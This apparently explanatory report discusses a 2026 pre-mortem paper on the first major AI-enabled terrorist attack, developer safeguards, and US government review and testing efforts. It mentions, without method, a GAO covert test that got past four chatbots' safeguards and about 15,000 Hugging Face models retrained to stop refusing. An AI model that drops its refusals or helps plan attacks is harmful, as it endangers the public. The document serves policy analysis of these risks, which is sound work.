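In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and ask what led to it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee et al., 2026), published by the Belfer Center on 15 October, applies this method to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, is a co-author. The paper examines how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, outlines two hypothetical attacks, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled attack may happen.

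Casper explained in the Harvard Gazette that the group counts an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, because some laws on frontier AI use similar thresholds. An attack could easily exceed these thresholds without changing what states can do. Such an attack might be the limited kind that Scott Alexander expects to serve as a warning. Casper hopes the pre-mortem will help prevent the first major event, or at least better inform the debate afterwards so that it doesn't happen again.

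He predicts that a very large attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He thinks developers of closed models already have the tools to make consistent misuse very difficult, so the risk from their models depends largely on whether they use them. They can leave hazardous biological research out of the training data, train the model to refuse even cleverly disguised requests, and monitor both conversations and users. The best current refusal training takes more than a million hours of computing on AI chips, which is expensive for a small developer.

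Restrictions also burden legitimate users. A model that can help with legitimate virology experiments can probably help with dangerous ones, so a developer can't maximize both usefulness and safety. A developer that offers every biologist its most capable model accepts more risk than one that limits the model's virology skills or checks who is asking.

Casper's confidence in closed models may still be justified even though GAO succeeded against all four chatbots. GAO tested conventional attacks, and developers may put more effort into blocking help with biological weapons. Casper's claim is also about what the best safeguards can do, while GAO tested the safeguards four companies were using. If both are right, some developers had failed to apply the best safeguards to serious conventional attacks.

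Distributors decide which modified models people can easily find. Casper says that searching Hugging Face with the right keywords brings up 15,000 models that users have trained to stop refusing requests. Many of these are presumably small or near-copies of each other, so the count is a poor measure of how dangerous the best one is. Still, a person who can't retrain a model can download one that somebody else has retrained, unless the site removes it.

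Casper thinks that something will eventually happen, and that the risk is credible within months or a year or two, "if not now". He is more confident about cyber attacks than about biological or chemical ones, where less research is public. He mentions an attack in India in which, he says, someone consulted AI models about harmful substances such as ricin. This is evidence that people will ask AI models about such substances, but it doesn't show whether the answers helped.

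He thinks open models stay about six months behind, and in October he said one might match the cyber skills of Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. If that happens, the buffer for those skills will have ended, although GPT-6 Astra and its successor are already considerably more capable.

Casper describes risk management for governments as making catastrophic incidents less frequent and easier to endure. In the insurance model, denying access mainly reduces the rate *λ* and preparation mainly reduces the cost *ξ*, so halving both cuts the expected loss by three quarters. This is a good reason to do some of each, unless one is far more expensive.

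### What governments do now

The main American measure for reviewing powerful models is an executive order of 2 June 2026. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, it gave agencies until 1 August to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. They also had to develop a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

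Such reviews could lengthen the adaptation buffer, because the government may learn about a dangerous capability before the public does. But a hospital can't prepare for a threat described only in a classified document, so officials would have to turn the results into advice that ordinary organisations can use. Developers can also decline a voluntary review, and the leading open-weight developers in the 2026 cyber tests were Chinese, so an American review may have little effect on what a terrorist group can download.

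CAISI also has agreements with the major AI developers to test models before release. The agreements cover cyber attacks, biological risks and chemical weapons. They don't treat terrorism as a separate category, so a bombing planned with a chatbot, for example, would fall outside all three. As of July, there appeared to be no plan to systematically measure how leading models respond to requests for help with a terrorist attack.

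In a letter dated 17 March 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asked the Government Accountability Office to find out how AI has changed what violent extremists can do and how it has affected the work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The letter also asked how those agencies work with technology companies to detect and disrupt extremists' use of AI. The answers could help others respond in time, because a company that notices a plot has to know whom to tell.

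Senator Maggie Hassan separately requested GAO's covert test. She is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee and says one of its first hearings in the new Congress will examine AI risks to homeland security and critical infrastructure, MeriTalk reports. She also wants legislation quickly. So far, however, the letter, the test and the planned hearing are ways to learn about terrorist use, and none requires developers to act against it.

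Juelich writes in Homeland Security Newswire that the US government is "slowly waking up" to the danger. Anthropic has begun to measure part of what the official tests leave out. Juelich reports that its Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, examined conventional weapons and the use of intelligence to choose targets. The team found that models could do some tasks that previously only a few highly trained experts could do.

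Ryan Brobst, in Breaking Defense, wants developers to treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire terrorism specialists. That would address the way terrorists usually kill people, and could prevent the sort of attack that he fears would lead to heavy-handed regulation. It would do less to counter a strategic weapon, which would most likely be biological or cyber. Existing tests cover both, but they can only reveal a dangerous capability, so someone still has to keep the model from spreading or prepare for the attack.
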